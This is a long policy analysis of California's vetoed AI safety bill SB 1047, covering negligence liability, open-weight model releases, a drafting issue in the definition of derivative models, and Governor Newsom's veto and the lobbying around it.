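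Most of the opponents' complaint fails under these conditions. Li objected that developers could not foresee every use of their models, but the bill covered only a short list of disasters, as Marcus pointed out in an open letter to her. Mozilla and the AI organisations EleutherAI and Hugging Face had written that the maker of a word processor cannot guarantee that no user will write a ransom note with it. Under SB 1047, a ransom note would have failed at least the first three conditions. If a harm was truly unforeseeable, a reasonable person would not have guarded against it, so the developer would not have breached its duty.

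In negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if a person could have anticipated that kind of harm, even without knowing the details. A landlord who leaves a building's front door unlocked can foresee a burglary without knowing who the burglar will be. SB 1047 named the kinds of harm and would have required developers to test for them, so a company could no longer have argued that it had never thought of an attack on a power grid. Opponents were right that the bill would have made companies answer for some crimes committed by strangers, but they were wrong to call those crimes unforeseeable.

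The academics' list also simplifies the law. Neither an injunction nor a penalty required a critical harm. The ban on release applied whenever a model posed an "unreasonable risk" and did not mention how careful the developer had been. A court would probably have treated the tests of risk and care as the same, though a lawyer for the state could have argued otherwise, because a risk that a careful company accepts after thorough testing is hard to call unreasonable.

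### Jail, guarantees and other claims that expired

Y Combinator's claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software, quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024), was never true. As Wiener replied, a wrong prediction made in good faith is not perjury.

Andreessen Horowitz made the argument more carefully, pointing out in a letter that officers would have to swear to the nature and size of risks that nobody could measure, and could face prosecution for leaving one out. This objection had slightly more merit than Wiener allowed, because California treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a false one. An officer who swore without qualification that a model was harmless would have risked prosecution, but one who described the evidence and its gaps would not. The firm's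 other objection, probably the better one, was that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates useless to readers. The August amendments removed the perjury clause, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which the bill's supporters circulated, confirms that no criminal penalty remained.

Opponents also claimed that companies would have to guarantee safety. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, complained in April that the certainty the bill required was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". The *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, published by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, described a duty to guarantee that nobody could misuse a model. Both were attacking an exemption in the spring text that developers could decline to claim. The June standard of "reasonable assurance" expressly did not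 demand certainty. Mozilla then made a better and almost opposite complaint, that the definition of "reasonable assurance" was too open-ended.

Changes made in August also weakened some of Andreessen Horowitz's other objections. The firm had warned that competitors could obtain a developer's safety documents through a public records request, but the final text exempted the protocols and audit reports from such requests. The firm had objected that a court could order a company to delete its model. The final text no longer listed deletion as a remedy, although a court could still grant any relief it thought appropriate.

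### What a court would call reasonable

The amendments left the standard itself uncertain. On 30 August, the software association SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association (SIIA and CTA, 2024) repeated Meta's complaint about missing standards when they asked Newsom for a veto. The R Street Institute's second letter, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, credited the supporters with amending the bill in good faith but objected that it still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. The Senate committee's staff, who were otherwise sympathetic, had warned in the spring that "reasonable" appeared in so many of the bill's definitions that people might struggle to interpret it.

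The final text gave courts four factors to consider: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risk. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a company could do well on all four and still lose in court. Anthropic had asked for the first factor in July.

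Courts have good reason not to let an industry set its own standard of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed the forecast and lost their barges in a storm. The court held the owners liable even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Under the same reasoning, three or four AI laboratories could not have lowered the standard by agreeing, openly or not, to test very little, and a company could not have protected itself just by copying its rivals.

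A jury would have judged whether a developer took reasonable care after a disaster, when the warning signs look clearer than they did beforehand. The state's guidance on preventing unreasonable risk was not due until January 2027, a year after penalties became available, and following it was optional. Anthropic noted that auditors had to check compliance with all the duties, including reasonable care, so an auditor might in practice have decided what those duties required before any judge did. Anthropic thought this was likely to turn out well but was not sure.

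These objections have some weight, but they apply to negligence law in general, including the ordinary lawsuits AI developers face today. Without the bill, developers would have faced the same vague standard with no list of factors. The bill made that vagueness a bigger problem for developers mainly by making a lawsuit more likely, since the Attorney General has a budget for such cases and most victims do not.

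### Who should bear the cost

The academics' main argument for liability was economic. They thought the cost of a disaster should fall on "the actors best placed to prevent the harm". The attacker deserves the blame but will rarely have $500 million, and the victims have the least power to prevent the attack. A developer can test the model, filter requests and watch for suspicious accounts, and it will spend more on all of these if it expects to pay for negligence. California legislators reasoned similarly a year later when they considered AB 316, which Newsom signed in October 2025. It prevents a developer from defending itself by arguing that its AI acted autonomously. In its analysis of the bill, the Legislature described negligence law as a reason for companies to invest in safety.

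The academics claimed that if liability changed a company's decision to release a model, "that could only be because the developer itself believes the risk" is too high. That claim is wrong whenever most of the model's benefits go to other people and the company cannot be sure of winning in court.

Suppose a release would earn a developer $2 million and bring everyone else $200 million in benefits. The developer has tested the model carefully and estimates a 1% chance of an attack that causes $600 million in damage, an expected loss of $6 million. The release would be good for society overall. If careful developers always win in court, this one expects to pay no damages and releases the model. If it thinks a jury would have a 50% chance of finding against it, it expects to pay $3 million, more than it would earn, and doesn't release the model.

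The example assumes a developer that gains very little from its own model. It fits a company that gives models away better than one that sells them, so the argument mattered most for open release. For a company earning billions from a model, an expected cost of $3 million would change nothing except perhaps its testing budget, which is what the academics wanted. The effect of the unclear standard depends on the business more than either side admitted. The Legislature could have reduced the problem for both kinds of company with a clearer standard that protected those following approved guidance.

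### A $600 million attack on a power grid

Suppose that a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a model, and an attacker then uses the model to break into the control systems of California's power grid, causing $600 million of damage.

A cyberattack on a power grid that causes $600 million in losses has to qualify as a critical harm. The grid is critical infrastructure under the bill's definition, and $600 million is above the $500 million minimum, which would have risen with inflation from 2026. The model must also have carried out the attack or given precise instructions for it, so a general explanation of how substations work would not be enough. The bill did not define damage. If $250 million went to repairs and $350 million was lost business, the developer's lawyers would argue that only the repairs count and that the attack falls below the minimum. This example assumes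 that the court counts both.

The model's computing cost is well above $100 million, so it is covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations, as is assumed here.

Next, the model must have materially enabled the attack with something that an ordinary person could not reasonably have found elsewhere. If it only repeated a published description of a flaw and a published program for exploiting it, the bill excludes the harm and the case ends. According to the supporters' summary, judges would ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm without the model. If the model found an unreported flaw and wrote the code to exploit it, the answer appears to be no.

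The remaining question is whether the developer took reasonable care. In a first hypothetical case, the developer's protocol promised to test whether the model could attack industrial control systems, but managers skipped the test to meet a release date. Competitors ran similar tests and blocked such requests. After an attack, investigators find that the model writes the code on the first request. All four factors count against the developer. The state must still show that the violation caused the damage, which should not be difficult because an afternoon of testing would have exposed the problem.

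The penalty for a first violation would be at most 10% of $200 million, or $20 million. If the company had violated the law before, the limit would be $60 million. The bill did not make clear whether skipping the test and then releasing the model would count as two violations in the same lawsuit. If they did, the total could reach $80 million. The caps are based on computing cost alone, so if $60 million of the $200 million had gone to salaries and data, the first cap would drop to $14 million.

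The largest of these penalties, $20 million, is about 3% of the $600 million in damage. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, potentially for the full amount, and punitive damages if the managers had consciously ignored the danger. The grid's owner and anyone injured in the blackout could have brought their own negligence claims. Shops that lost only a week's trade probably could not have sued, and the bill left open whether the state could have recovered that money for them.

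In another version of this case, only the testing differs. The developer ran the promised tests with outside experts, found that the model had some ability to attack control systems, and added filters and monitoring at least as good as its competitors'. The attacker got around them by splitting the job into hundreds of harmless-looking requests from different accounts, a method nobody had reported before. The damage is the same and the first three conditions still hold, but the developer has probably not breached its duty. If so, it would owe no penalty or damages under the bill, although it would have had to defend its choices to a jury that already knew about the damage.

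The attack would also have changed what reasonable care required. Once the method was known, a developer that kept selling the model without doing anything about it would have been in much the same legal position as the one that skipped its tests, and the Attorney General could have asked for an injunction without waiting for a second blackout.

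## Whether companies could still have released open models

The developer in the power-grid example could respond to a new kind of attack by changing its filters, closing accounts or withdrawing the model, but only while the model runs on servers it controls. Once a company has released a model's weights, other people hold copies that the company cannot repair or recall. LeCun was referring to this kind of release when he predicted that SB 1047 would "essentially kill open source AI".

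The bill did not ban the release of model weights or set separate rules for it. According to the campaign's question-and-answer page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, developers could open-source any covered model once they had run safety tests and reasonably concluded that it lacked certain highly hazardous capabilities. Parts of the page describe the bill before the August amendments, but the final text had much the same effect. LeCun's prediction therefore depends on whether developers of open models could have met the duties the bill set for all covered models.

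### Shutdown and the copies other people hold

The shutdown duty caused the most alarm. In its May statement, the AI Alliance interpreted the duty as requiring developers to be able to shut down a model and everything derived from it, and objected that developers lose control of a model as soon as a third party downloads it. If that interpretation had been right, developers of open models could have complied only by building in a remote off switch, which anyone with the weights could probably have removed.

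The objection does not apply to the final bill. The June text limited the shutdown duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", and the final text added the same limit for the covered model itself. An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the duty did not cover copies on other people's computers. Staff of the State Assembly's privacy committee wrote that people who download models could "rest easy" because the bill required no "immutable kill switch".

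Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, correctly argued, against its opponents, that the clause favoured open release. His *Guide to SB 1047* described the limit as a special exemption for open models, because the developer of a closed model had to be able to stop every copy, while the developer of an open one had to be able to stop only its own. He also thought this could become a serious problem, since nobody could shut down an open model that proved dangerous.

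Another provision came closer to covering the copies of a model that other people run. It would have required cloud companies to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train "or operate" models, if the customer had bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A start-up running an open model on a few rented machines would not have come near that amount, but a company serving one to millions of people might have. The bill did not say when a cloud company had to shut the resources down.

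### Testing for what other people might do

The duties that applied before release would have been harder to meet. A developer's protocol would have had to explain how its tests dealt with "post-training modification", which the California Legislature defined to include fine-tuning, connecting the model to tools and "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse". The spring version of the bill already counted a capability as hazardous even if it would appear only after fine-tuning, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

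The bill's tests could take safeguards into account "as appropriate". This helps the developer of a closed model a great deal, because every request has to pass through the developer's filters. But anyone holding an open model can remove its safeguards. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used a single graphics processor and less than $200 to undo most of the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters. The developer of an open model would therefore have had to consider what the model could do without its refusals.

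The opponents of SB 1047 were right that it would have been stricter in practice for companies that publish their models' weights. If two companies had identical models that could write working attacks on industrial control systems when nothing stopped them, the one selling access through its own servers could block such requests, watch for suspicious accounts and argue that the remaining risk was reasonable. Filters would offer little protection once the other company published its weights, so it would probably have had to hold the model back or train a version without the ability, perhaps by leaving out the relevant data.

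The extra burden on open releases came from a real difference between publishing a model's weights and selling access to it, and it applied only if the model was dangerous without its safeguards. If tests had found no dangerous ability, a company could have published the weights about as easily as it could have sold access. The bill would therefore have stopped some open releases but not all, and the number would have depended on how many covered models were dangerous without their safeguards.

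The bill would also have required developers to take reasonable care that people could trace the actions of a model and its derivatives, a duty that would have been harder to meet for open models. A company that runs its own model can check its logs, but it has no logs from copies that other people run. The qualification "to the extent reasonably possible" would probably have excused developers from doing what nobody knows how to do.

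The second duty was to send the Attorney General a yearly statement for as long as the model remained in public use or available for it. A closed developer could have ended this duty by retiring the model, but an open developer could not have retired copies already on thousands of hard drives. It could have argued that those copies were derivatives outside its control, which the clause did not count, though the bill left this unclear. The expense would have been small for Meta and more serious for a non-profit group.

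Companies building on open models had much less to fear. In the spring, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that the bill gave "special treatment" to derivative models, which discouraged newcomers from training their own, according to the Senate analysis reproduced by CalMatters. In the same document, a coalition of other trade associations made nearly the opposite complaint, that the bill covered any fine-tuning by customers. The Chamber's description was closer to the final text, which placed no duties on a company that fine-tuned below the thresholds.

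### The $10 million slip

The apparent drafting mistake in the final text matters most for open models. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3x10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Removing a model's refusals costs far less, so a literal reading of the definition left out the modification that most worried the bill's supporters.

The supporters described the bill differently. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines a derivative as any copy or modified version, with no minimum cost. Mowshowitz wrote that a fine-tune costing less than $10 million remained the original developer's responsibility. The earlier drafts support them. The Assembly committee's June analysis and a July summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) both give the limit as 3x10^25 operations, with no cost condition.

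Law firms interpreted the August text differently. Pillsbury described fine-tuned copies as derivatives without mentioning a minimum cost. Inside Global Tech kept the $10 million condition but turned the limit on operations into a minimum, which would make a derivative almost the same as a new covered model. The text on CalMatters has the same wording, so it is not a misprint in one copy of the bill.

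The two readings give these results for someone who has downloaded a covered model:

| What the person does | Literal reading | Supporters' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model unchanged | Derivative | Derivative |
| Deletes a filter program that came with it | Derivative | Derivative |
| Spends $50,000 on fine-tuning to remove its refusals | Not a derivative | Derivative |
| Does the same, then combines the result with hacking software | Derivative | Derivative |
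| Spends $12 million on fine-tuning with 1.6x10^25 operations | Derivative | Derivative |

The literal reading makes little sense. If two people removed the same protection, one by deleting a program and the other by retraining the model, only the first would have made a derivative. Fine-tuned copies would also have stopped qualifying on their own as computing became cheaper, unless the state raised the limit on operations. A fine-tune can cost more than $10 million and stay within 3x10^25 operations only while 10^26 operations cost more than about $33 million. Mowshowitz expected the price to fall below that by January 2027.

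The drafters probably copied the $10 million condition from the definition of a new covered model, where it protects small fine-tuners, into the definition of a derivative, where it has the reverse effect. To get the result the supporters described, the drafters should have defined a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if it falls below either threshold.

Supporters read the bill as treating the $50,000 fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the original model. On that reading, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to keep the copy from causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and could not have released the model if such copies posed an unreasonable risk.

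On the literal reading, the developer's protocol would still have had to cover post-training modification, whatever the modification cost. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent the original model from materially enabling a critical harm, and the model has enabled an attacker who starts from it and spends $50,000 modifying it. The developer would mainly have escaped the duty to make the altered copy traceable, and the parts of the safeguards duty and the release ban that name derivatives.

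A court would probably have adopted the supporters' reading, because the bill told judges to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. A developer facing a penalty could have replied that it was entitled to rely on the bill's wording. Either way, the opponents were right to think that the maker of an open model might have to answer for cheap changes made by strangers. Calvin wrote that a developer would not be liable if a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, but this assurance was narrower than it sounds because few criminals can spend $100 million on computing.

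### Releases that nobody can undo

Bengio's best argument was that mistakes are harder to correct once a model's weights are public. A company that runs its own model can fix a danger it discovers after release, but a company that has published the weights can only offer a safer version, which an attacker has no reason to download. Bengio concluded that publishing weights requires more care than selling access. This holds even for someone who thinks a dangerous mistake is unlikely, because the mistake would last much longer.

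His example was an open model that people had used to make child sexual abuse images. It shows that nobody can recall a model once it is public, but SB 1047 would not have prevented the abuse. Image generators of that kind cost a small fraction of $100 million to train, and the abuse was not among the bill's critical harms.

LeCun's best argument was that much of AI research and business depends on open models. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face made the same argument, and added that outsiders need a model's weights to examine it properly. The study in which researchers removed Llama 2's safeguards for $200 supports them, since it was possible only because Meta had published the model. The break-in at Hugging Face also supports them, because its staff needed an open-weight model to analyse the attack.

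These benefits come mostly from models far below the bill's threshold. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight of the graphics processors used to train it. Compressed versions fit, but most start-ups and university departments still can't afford such a server, so they either rent access or use smaller models that the bill would not have covered. Opponents could answer that developers often train small models on the output of large ones, so losing the largest open models would eventually affect everyone else.

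The two arguments are hard to compare because Bengio's concerned rare, very large losses and LeCun's concerned a steady benefit spread over many users. Neither man tried to estimate the size of the losses or the benefit for a model above the threshold.

### Risk compared with what

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) proposes assessing open foundation models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add compared with closed models and older technology such as web search. A foundation model is a general model that others adapt to their own uses.

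*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a conference at Columbia University, lists six steps for assessing the risk of releasing a model's weights. An analyst specifies the threat, then the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk that releasing the weights adds, assesses how hard that added risk is to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty.

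The method can be applied to a beginner who wants to build a virus with the help of an open model whose refusals have been removed. The existing risk is what the same person could do with the internet. Existing defences include companies that check orders for synthetic DNA, and these checks work regardless of where the buyer got advice. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with unfiltered models, which are much like open models with their refusals removed, did no better on the core tasks than novices with only the internet. The uncertainty is large because the trial could have missed a doubling of the odds and did not test trained biologists. The evidence suggests that the marginal risk from beginners was low in mid-2025, but that nobody had measured it well for experts.

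Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence weak for several kinds of misuse. They thought the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws was low, because there was already experience with earlier tools. That judgement predates the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents by more than two years, and it needs to be reassessed. They expected the risk to change as models and defences improved.

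Supporters said SB 1047 already worked this way, and the walkthrough claims that it counted "only" marginal risks. That is roughly true if the comparison is with web search, but not if it is with closed models. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could get from sources "other than a covered model or covered model derivative". If five closed covered models would all give an attacker the same instructions, the developer of a sixth, open one could not have relied on that exclusion, even though the sixth might add very little risk under the method of Kapoor and colleagues.

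The drafters made this distinction because, if each developer could point to its rivals, five careless companies could all have escaped the law. The developer of the sixth model could still have argued that the attacker would have caused the same harm without that model, since judges were expected to consider that question, according to the walkthrough. But a lawyer advising on a release could not have promised that this argument would succeed in court.

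### Llama 3.1 and what came after

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, four weeks after Sherman sent the company's letter against the bill. It was the largest open model any leading American company had published. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that training the model took 3.8x10^25 operations. This matches a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token of training text: 6 x 405 billion x 15.6 trillion is about 3.8x10^25.

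Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 38% of the computing power in the bill's threshold, so it would not have been a covered model, and neither Meta nor anyone who altered it would have had duties under the bill. Its cost does not affect this result, but it shows how uncertain the bill's second condition, a training cost above $100 million, could be. Meta's model card reports 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, which would cost $62 million at $2 an hour and $123 million at $4. The total passes $100 million at about $3.24 an hour. Stanford University's AI Index later estimated the cost at $170 million, which implies about $5.50 an hour. A developer whose costs were near $100 million would have had some freedom to choose its estimate, as long as the estimate was reasonable.

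On 31 July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Llama 4 would probably need almost ten times as much computing as Llama 3. Training it would therefore have taken about 3.8x10^26 operations and cost some $600 million, even at $2 per GPU-hour. Meta had good reason to expect that the bill would cover its next flagship, so its opposition concerned a model it was planning to build.

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick with open weights. Their model card reports 5 million processor hours for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick. Even at the AI Index's rate, each cost less than $30 million to train, so SB 1047 would not have covered them. Meta announced a far larger model, Behemoth, at the same time but did not release it. Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters for each token, so it would have crossed the bill's computing threshold after about 58 trillion tokens, nearly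 four times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on.

Meta said it had used Behemoth to help train Maverick through distillation, in which a small model is trained on the output of a large one. The bill does not seem to have covered distilled models, because a derivative had to be a copy of a covered model and a distilled model is a new one. Even if companies had kept every covered model on their own servers, they could have openly released smaller models trained on the output of those models, and the bill's duties would have applied only to the covered models.

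Meta has become more selective about open release even with no law like SB 1047 in force. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He cited safety, though a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model also has commercial reasons to keep its weights private. Muse Spark, the flagship that followed Llama 4, came out in April 2026 without downloadable weights, but Meta did release the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, that August. LeCun's forecast assumed that without the bill Meta would keep publishing its best models, which it did not do.

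### How far open models trail closed ones

The effect of an open release also depends on how soon someone else would have published an equally capable model. Edwards and Emberson, of the research group Epoch AI, reported in May 2026 that *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. That figure is an average, and the gap for hacking could be longer or shorter. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities to a small group of testers in September 2026. If the gap for hacking were also four months, anyone could download a model with similar abilities in early 2027.

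For Bengio's side, the irreversibility of an open release is more urgent when open models are only a short time behind closed ones. Safeguards on a closed model protect the public only until an open model catches up, which gives software companies a few months to repair the flaws that the closed model can find. A law requiring developers to test open models before release could lengthen that delay.

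SB 1047 would have delayed the open release of a dangerous model only for developers that do business in California. *What policy makers need to know about AI*, published by the research company Answer.AI in June 2024, named three leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and two from China, Alibaba's Qwen2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and judged the Chinese models generally stronger. If Meta had held back a dangerous model and a Chinese company had published a similar one a few months later, the bill would have delayed the public release of such a model by only those few months.

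The same facts count against LeCun's prediction. Answer.AI, which also opposed the bill, thought the June text would cover almost no large models and would block large open-source development only if legislators or courts widened it. Start-ups could still have used every open model below the threshold, and any above it that foreign companies published. They stood to lose only the very largest American open models, and only those that the developers' own tests had shown to be dangerous or the developers' lawyers thought too risky to publish.

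## Newsom's veto and the argument over model size

On 17 September 2024, twelve days before the veto, Newsom raised a concern about open models much like LeCun's. He said at Salesforce's annual conference that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", as Lazzaro reported in *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills* (2024). But in his veto message to the State Senate on 29 September, Newsom (2024) did not mention open source and wrote mainly about the size of the models the bill would have covered.

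### The message, passage by passage

Newsom agreed with Bengio that the danger deserved a law and with LeCun on what such a law should regulate, though he named neither of them. His best-known objection, that small models may be dangerous too, did not come from either man.

| What Newsom wrote | Closest to | Why |
|---|---|---|
| California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies | LeCun | He had warned that the bill would damage the state's technology industry |
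| He had signed other bills on "current, rapidly evolving risks" | Neither | Lofgren was the one who wanted legislators to put present harms first |
| "Smaller, specialized models" may be as dangerous as large ones, or more so | Neither | Bengio defended the bill for sparing small developers, and LeCun wanted fewer rules on models |
| The bill might curtail innovation | LeCun | He had made the same forecast |
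| The bill ignored whether a system works in a high-risk setting or makes critical decisions | LeCun | He wanted governments to regulate products |
| California cannot wait for a major catastrophe, and companies must adopt safety protocols | Bengio | This was the core of his case |
| A law needs an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI | Neither | Meta and Lofgren had argued that the science was not ready |
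| The problem is real, and California may have to act without Congress | Bengio | LeCun doubted the first part, and OpenAI and Lofgren the second |

In the passage on catastrophe, Newsom wrote that he agreed with Wiener and disagreed with anyone who saw "no problem here to solve". LeCun had not gone quite that far, but he thought the problem was too distant to regulate. Newsom also rejected the argument that national security is a matter for the federal government. After the veto, Lofgren praised evidence-based rules but repeated that the federal government should handle the matter, according to KQED's *California Blinks*.

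Newsom was vaguer about evidence and did not explain what he meant by a trajectory analysis. The term most naturally means a study of how fast AI's abilities are growing, the trend Bengio's side had relied on. Senator Scott Wiener replied that any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd". That was too strong for biology, where the published experiments had found no significant effect. Newsom pointed to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, as a source of better evidence, a position close to Meta's complaint about missing standards. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the institute's name in June 2025.

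The figure of 32 companies out of 50 comes from a Forbes list, according to a press release from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. That list ranks privately held companies, so it leaves out Google and Meta, and most of the firms on it were far too small to spend $100 million on training a model. The figure is therefore much more informative about the start-ups LeCun feared for than about the companies that would have had duties under the bill.

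Newsom did not mention liability either. He wrote that there must be "severe consequences for bad actors", a phrase that could refer to criminals, careless companies or both, but he did not discuss the duty of care or the Attorney General's powers. Liability and open models had worried Meta most. Newsom's silence on open models cannot mean he was indifferent to them, because he had raised the subject himself on 17 September.

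### What he had said before the veto

Newsom's other remarks that month were mostly about California's lead in the industry. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said at the same conference, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical, and he called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical". He also said that he felt responsible for addressing the "more extreme concerns" about AI, and that even its biggest promoters shared them.

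On 17 September, Newsom worried that the bill would burden people with few resources. On 29 September, he objected that it left out small models. The two complaints are consistent if he thought the bill was too hard on open general models and missed dangerous small ones. But they call for opposite amendments, and covering small models would have alarmed the open-source community far more. Wiener summed up the veto message as a complaint that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

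Mowshowitz, in a commentary on his blog, thezvi, did not believe that Newsom would have signed a broader bill. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which draws on anonymous supporters of the bill, says that nobody opposed it for sparing small models. Both writers supported the bill, but there is evidence for their view. Wiener said that the governor's office did not engage with his office while the bill was in the Legislature. If Newsom had wanted the bill to cover small models, his staff had more than six months to ask. The law he signed a year later also uses training compute to determine which developers it covers. Model size therefore probably did not decide the veto, although Newsom may well have believed what he wrote about it.

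Mowshowitz also looked for signs that investors feared the bill. On 17 September bettors on Polymarket cut the chance of a signature from 46% to 20%, yet he found no substantial movement in technology shares that day or on the first day of trading after the veto. He concluded that the bill could not have mattered much to the industry. This test works for Nvidia, which would lose sales if AI development slowed sharply, but it is little help in judging LeCun's forecast, because the start-ups he expected to fail are not publicly traded.

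### The lobbying

Eight House Democrats from California, led by Lofgren, pressed Newsom for a veto in a letter on 15 August, saying the bill would create unnecessary economic risks "with very little public safety benefit", as Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reports. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, who represents San Francisco, also urged him not to sign, according to Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. OpenAI did the same. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had already told Wiener in a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2024) that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state.

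Meta wrote to Newsom's staff in June. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state government in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). That money covered SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, so nobody can tell from the total how much they spent on this bill.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a friend of Newsom's, as a lobbyist, according to Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Newsom's attendance at Kinney's birthday dinner in November 2020, against his own COVID advice, had helped fuel the campaign to recall him. Ron Conway, an investor in AI companies, gave more than $100,000 to Newsom's defence against the recall, the Los Angeles Times reports. The evidence that Conway lobbied against SB 1047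 is weaker, coming from second-hand reports and Astral Codex Ten's anonymous sources.

Li's role was mostly public. The congressional letter and Pelosi's statement both cited her Fortune article, and on the day of the veto Newsom named her among the experts who would advise the state on new safeguards. Ng, celebrating the veto, wrote that Li and her Stanford institute had "connected with politicians". None of this shows that she spoke to Newsom about the bill before the veto.

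Newsom's veto message also shares some wording with the letter from eight members of Congress. They had called the methods of AI safety "still in their infancy" and accused the bill of neglecting "demonstrable" risks. Newsom called AI itself "still in its infancy" and praised federal work on "demonstrable risks". He could have taken the terms from the letter, but they were common in the debate by September, so the overlap is weak evidence that he did.

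Other explanations for the veto are inference. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers saw lobbying by technology and venture capital firms, and opposition from Congress, as key factors. Mowshowitz also cited Newsom's presidential ambitions. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* that Newsom had told the paper that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was". This is close to an admission that persuasion mattered, but he did not say who had persuaded him.

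More than 125 actors, directors and others in entertainment also asked Newsom to sign the bill, as did their union, Elon Musk and many scientists. In a poll that Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, had helped to word, Californians favoured it by 62% to 25%, although few of them had probably thought about the subject for long. Newsom was also willing to go against the industry. The same year, he signed a law against addictive social media feeds for children, over the objections of a trade group whose members include Meta and Google.

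Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, offered KQED a less sinister explanation. Few people in Sacramento could predict what the bill would do to the industry, many people said the bill was dangerous, and a veto may have looked like the safer choice. A governor in that position can decide on a veto without a donor's direction, but he still depends on people to explain the subject to him, and the companies had the money to send many of them.

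### Training compute as a test of danger

Whatever his motives, Newsom raised a serious question about whether the law should judge a model by the cost and computation that went into it or by its "actual risks".

SB 1047 would have used both model size and tests of risk. Training compute and cost would have determined which developers had to test their models, and the test results would have determined which models they could release. A law based directly on actual risks would still have to specify who must measure them. If it required everyone to, a student with a small model would have to run the same tests as OpenAI. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, but not to determine whether a model is safe.

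The case for using compute as the filter comes from research on how models improve with size. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many language models and measured their loss, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. When the model's size and the amount of data were chosen well, the loss was proportional to C^(-0.05), where C is the training compute. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times the compute lowers it by about 21%.

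These gains look small, but the relationship held across an enormous range of sizes, and models with a lower loss have usually been better at a wide variety of tasks. Legislators in 2023 and 2024 therefore had good reason to expect that the next, larger generation would be more capable. But the formula does not predict particular abilities, such as whether a model will be able to help make a nerve agent.

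Compute is also a practical trigger for regulation because a company has to reserve processors in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins. It can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a model to test. SB 1047 placed some duties on developers before training, and a test result could not have triggered those duties.

Newsom was right that small, specialised models can be dangerous. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes how Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues took a drug-design model that normally avoided toxic molecules and made it seek them out. The model was tiny compared with a chatbot, but in less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of the molecules, and making them would have been the hard part.

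Larger biological models also fall well short of the bill's threshold. ESM3, a protein-design model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a hundredth of SB 1047's threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. ESM3 exceeds that lower threshold by a factor of ten. SB 1047 used only the general threshold.

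One more clause would have closed the gap, so the gap was a better reason to amend the bill than to veto it. Newsom answered that a law covering only large models might give the public "a false sense of security". This is possible, but he offered no evidence, and he could have made the same complaint about any of the 17 narrower AI bills he signed that season.

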